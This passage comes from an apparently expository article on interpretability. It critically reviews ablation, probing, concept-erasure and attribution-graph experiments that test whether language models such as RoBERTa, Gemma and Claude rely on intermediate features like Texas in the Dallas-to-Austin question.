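| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34% | 8% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other mechanisms they haven't found. They also cite Maar (2025). *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* identified circuits for changing the colour of discs, and these circuits don't fit this kind of local rule. Accuracy at predicting legal moves stayed at 99.8%, so measuring only accuracy would have hidden most of the effect. Illegal moves normally have almost no probability, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them.

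## Composite judgements in language models

Some judgements about language follow rules almost as exact as those of Othello. "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but "I didn't eat an apple" doesn't imply "I didn't eat fruit". The word "didn't" reverses the direction of the inference, so it no longer runs from the narrower word to the broader one. Linguists use the term "monotonicity" for whether a context preserves or reverses this direction.

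| Change of word | Ordinary context | Reversing context |
|---|---|---|
| To a broader word (apple to fruit) | Follows | Doesn't follow |
| To a narrower word (fruit to apple) | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| To an unrelated word (apple to chair) | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |

The judgement of whether the new sentence follows is a composite of two constituents, the context and the relation between the words. The first two rows form an XOR of these constituents, so a model that lost either one could only guess on those rows.

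### Removing the features behind entailment

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this composite with INLP in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. Their main models were two versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that judged about 80% of such sentence pairs correctly. The researchers edited the activation that feeds each model's final classifier. In separate runs, they removed the word relation, the context, a six-way label combining the two, and the correct answer. The table gives accuracies before and after each edit.

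| Removed | Probe, model 1 | Task, model 1 | Probe, model 2 | Task, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 81% → 40% | 80% → 80% | 63% → 26% | 80% → 80% |
| Context | 88% → 41% | 80% → 80% | 90% → 47% | 80% → 80% |
| Both, as one label | 64% → 21% | 80% → 80% | 58% → 8% | 80% → 78% |
| The correct answer | 78% → 41% | 80% → 78% | 83% → 58% | 80% → 64% |

The first two rows are roughly what a serial wiring predicts, although Rozanova and colleagues find these results contradictory because the two constituents fully determine the answer. They made the edit at the last layer, where a model that uses the constituents would already have combined them. In an XOR, the answer has no covariance with either constituent, so erasing one can leave the answer intact.

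The last row is the main problem, because Model 1 could not have stayed 78% correct if the activation no longer contained the answer. INLP must have missed an encoding that the classifier uses. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the activation holds many copies of the information and that INLP deleted too few directions. They discount nonlinear traces on the grounds that the final classifier is linear. However, the standard RoBERTa classifier also has a nonlinear hidden layer, which could use such traces if INLP edited the activation before that layer.

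The probe scores are weak evidence of removal too. If the values are equally common, random guessing would get the context right half the time and the six-way label right a sixth of the time. The probes scored well below these rates, at 41% and 8%, which can happen when a probe fits a pattern in its training data that is reversed in the test data.

The usual random control did not reveal the failure. Deleting a few random directions from these large activations never affected the task, so the control could not distinguish an edit that does nothing from one that removes an unused feature. Removing the answer itself is a much better control, because an edit that works must lower performance on the task. It complements the earlier sanity check, which applies the edit to a classifier known not to use the feature.

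### Keeping only what the probes found

Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else:

h′ = (h·w₁)w₁ + (h·w₂)w₂ + …

The researchers added the directions one round at a time and measured how quickly task performance recovered. Performance rose sharply and immediately when they added the directions for the correct answer or the six-way label. The directions for the word relation worked nearly as well. The context directions did not work dramatically better than random ones, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the classifier relies on them.

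Keeping only a feature's directions is a more sensitive test than removing them when an activation holds many copies of the feature, since one copy is enough to restore performance. But it tests whether those directions are sufficient for the task, not whether the model needs them. It also doesn't show that the named feature is responsible. The relation between two words isn't enough to determine whether one sentence follows from another, so if the directions for that relation are sufficient for the task, they must also carry information about the context or the answer. Rozanova and colleagues acknowledge that probes can pick up such correlated features.

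Random directions are an erratic baseline for this test. As few as three sometimes restored a model's original accuracy and sometimes left it far lower. A single random draw could therefore make almost any feature look irrelevant, so the comparison needs many draws for each number of directions.

### Scrubbing syntax from a translation model

Correct translation is a looser composite than entailment, but the grammar it depends on is just as easy to specify. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences, either to translate them into Japanese or to convert them into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described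 indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

The models got nearly every familiar sentence right but did much worse on the new structures. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each model for a subnetwork that could handle the new structures by learning which weights to switch off. They used some of the new sentences to find the subnetwork and the rest to test it. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct.

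| Task | Part of the model | Indirect objects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole model | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Translation | Subnetwork | 91.4% | 57.0% |
| Formulas | Whole model | 55.3% | 0.1% |
| Formulas | Subnetwork | 91.2% | 12.4% |

To test whether these results depend on syntax, the researchers used concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer in turn. They erased either constituency (where phrases begin and end) or dependency (which word depends on which, and how). Completely erasing either one lowered the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero, except for dependency in the translation task.

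They also erased narrower features. Erasing only the constituency information about phrases attached to indirect objects lowered the subnetwork's accuracy on those sentences, but by much less than erasing all constituency information. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork partly relies on a method that doesn't use syntax. Another possibility is that the model applies a single rule to all phrases, using a general signal for phrase boundaries that the narrow erasure may leave largely in place.

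For phrases attached to subjects, the narrow erasure reduced accuracy almost as much as the complete one. Erasing constituency information about direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially for formulas. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetwork had learned to predict these phrases after direct objects, and that this reduced its accuracy.

The checks on the edit were less strict than they look. After most erasures, a new probe at the last layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences, and the highest figure was 9.7%. A probe that labels 70% of words correctly would get a ten-word sentence entirely right less than 3% of the time if its errors were independent, so accuracy per word would be more informative. The check for side damage was to translate each content word separately, which needs no syntax.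 Erasing constituency lowered scores on this task by 1 to 7 points, while erasing dependency did no harm.

Kumon and Yanaka count an output as wrong if any part of it is wrong, so modest general damage to the model could bring the score close to zero, and they report no random deletions for comparison. They also scrubbed the syntactic features from every layer, including layers where the model may already have combined them into something else.

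Their last experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing two models. They gave one model extra training sentences in which clauses such as "who left" described indirect objects, as a hint that indirect objects can have descriptions too. Accuracy on the new sentences rose by about 40 points. But after the researchers erased the syntax of phrases attached to indirect objects, the model with the hint did only slightly better than the one without it, so most of the improvement depended on the erased features. General damage from the erasure could explain this only if it happened to cancel the improvement.

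### Tracing a probe back to the features that feed it

All these experiments start from a constituent and measure its effects. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead start from a probe for the later concept and trace its score back to the features that produce it.

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder uses its dictionary features to reproduce an activation, while a transcoder uses them to reproduce what a network's MLP layers compute. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

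1. Train a probe for the concept at every layer. Its direction θ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, scaled to length 1.
2. Choose the layer where the average score θ·h of examples with the concept rises most steeply. Later layers may only carry the concept forward.
3. Run a prompt, replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and hold attention and the other nonlinear steps at their values for that prompt. Effects then pass between features in a linear way, so it is possible to calculate how much each feature contributes to the score.
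4. Keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect.
5. Do the same for the score of the model's next word, which gives a second set of features.
6. Delete the features that appear in only one set, or in both, and measure the probe's score and the next word.

For example, suppose a feature has strength 3 and writes in the direction (1, 2), and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The feature directly adds 3 × (0.6 + 1.6) = 6.6 to the probe's score. It may also add to the score indirectly, by activating other features.

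Palit and colleagues applied this method to four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts for each. The table shows the change in the probe's score after each deletion, followed by the percentage of prompts where the model's top prediction for the next word changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe's features only | Next word's features only | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 / 0% | −0.7 / 100% | −66.0 / 38% |
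| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 / 0% | +0.4 / 100% | −27.7 / 30% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 / 25% | 0.0 / 100% | −38.9 / 67% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 / 0% | +0.5 / 92% | +10.2 / 17% |

The paper concludes that the model represents a concept and chooses its next word through largely separate mechanisms. The second set of features is a useful control. It was larger than the first for every concept, yet deleting it hardly changed the probe's score, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the changes in score. But the method selects features by how much they contribute to the score, so deleting them is almost guaranteed to lower it. The unchanged next words are also less surprising than they seem, since the word that follows a toxic sentence often has nothing to do with its toxicity. A stricter test would be to ask the model whether the sentence is toxic.

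#### When the sign is reversed

The "reasoning" probe distinguishes questions that require combining several facts from questions that require only one. Its score was negative for every test prompt, and deleting its features raised the average from −21.4 to −16.4. Palit and colleagues interpret this as the same effect with the sign reversed, because they think the probe was detecting an absence of reasoning and the deletion weakened that signal.

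The probe's boundary lies midway between the average scores of the two classes and can be anywhere, but that interpretation assumes it is at zero. If the boundary were at −30, the probe would classify a prompt at −21.4 as reasoning, and the deletion would have strengthened that classification. If it were at zero, the deletion would have weakened a "not reasoning" classification. These cases support opposite conclusions about what the deleted features do, so the score should be reported relative to the boundary.

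A similar problem affects the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Deleting the sentiment probe's features changed its score from −0.47 to +2.40. The sign flipped and the magnitude grew about fivefold, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude.

Deleting a feature may greatly lower the score without affecting the concept. One of the features most useful for predicting the sentiment score was active in 87 of 100 prompts, and about equally active for good and bad reviews, so it probably detects film reviews in general. If good reviews score 30, bad ones score 10, and this feature adds 15 to both, deleting it halves the score of good reviews but leaves the gap between good and bad at 20. Ablation tests of a composite should therefore measure how well the probe still separates the two classes.

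Ablation could test whether a composite concept depends on lower-level features if the experimenter chose the features by meaning. For toxicity, Palit and colleagues found two informative features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. Deleting only these two would test whether the later concept of toxicity depends on them. The published experiment instead deleted about 190 features at a time, some of which may represent toxicity itself.

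### Suppressing "Texas"

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did choose features by their meaning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

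Researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace the score for "Austin" back through the model, then grouped the features by meaning. In the resulting attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the score for "Austin". The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model.

| Group suppressed | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
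|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | – |
| Say a capital | – | Words that aren't capitals |

The researchers also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This counterfactual edit is strong evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate step.

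Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, which goes further than removing them because these features can't normally be negative. If a "Texas" feature has strength 5 in this prompt and 0 in prompts about other states, setting it to −5 is a dose of −3 on the scale described earlier, while deleting it would be a dose of −1. The result shows how the model responds to an exaggerated "not Texas" signal.

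Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so any effect of the ablation on a feature before that layer must agree with the graph. Only effects on later features and on the answer can contradict the graph, so they consider the answer the most important evidence.

The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use both a direct route and one through "Texas". Some of the direct connection could come from the transcoder. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy network with known circuits in which such transcoders turned multi-step computations into sums of single steps, because that needs fewer active features. This bias would hide an intermediate step, so it can't explain why "Texas" appears, but it could exaggerate the direct route.

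Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Later work suggests this circuit is common. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a search for the intermediate step in 100 similar questions, half about US states and half about countries. An automatic procedure found it in 97, and people found it in two more. Setting the features for this step to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. *ADAG* (2026) traces the same Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder.

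### Dictionary features and labelled probes

A sparse dictionary needs no labels, so it can reveal an intermediate step that nobody thought to look for. However, someone has to name the features afterwards, and the names can be misleading. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds to law and government in Texas. Deleting every feature named "Texas" may still leave information about Texas in the activation, because several features usually share a meaning and a transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly. A labelled probe starts from a stated meaning, and refitting it after an edit shows whether the edit removed the feature. But the probe's direction may include correlated features that the model doesn't use.

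Anthropic's later study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a labelled direction with a kind of dictionary that has one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers found each direction by calculating how a small change in an activation affects, on average over many texts, the model's tendency to say that word, then or later.

The researchers first used these directions to swap intermediate steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Exchanging the "spider" and "ant" components of its activations changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped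 the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

Next, they built a labelled direction for each intermediate step by averaging activations over prompts that imply that step and subtracting the average over all the intermediate steps. They split each direction into a part made of up to 25 word directions and a remainder.

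| Part swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word directions held fixed | 85–90% | 6% |

Most of what the labelled direction contained therefore had little effect on the answer, and that effect came mostly from later layers turning this content back into word directions. Editing only the remainder would have changed most of the encoding, as measured by variance, with little effect on the answer.

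Testing only the word directions can also miss dependencies. In another experiment, the model read the start of a passage with lines of similar length and had to continue it. Changing the line length encoded in the word directions from the forties to the sixties changed the length the model gave when asked, but not where it broke the next line. The line breaks were in the right places, so the model must have tracked the length in some other form. A test of the word directions alone could have led to the conclusion that line breaks don't depend on line length.

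None of these experiments shows how well a model would do without any information about the intermediate step. For the Dallas question, an experimenter could fit LEACE on activations for many cities to erase the state at each layer before the answer appears. A new probe might still recover the state by memorising which cities belong to it. Testing the new probe on cities it wasn't trained on would show whether the model still represents the state itself. If that probe fails and the model still answers "Austin", the direct route from Dallas is enough to produce the answer.
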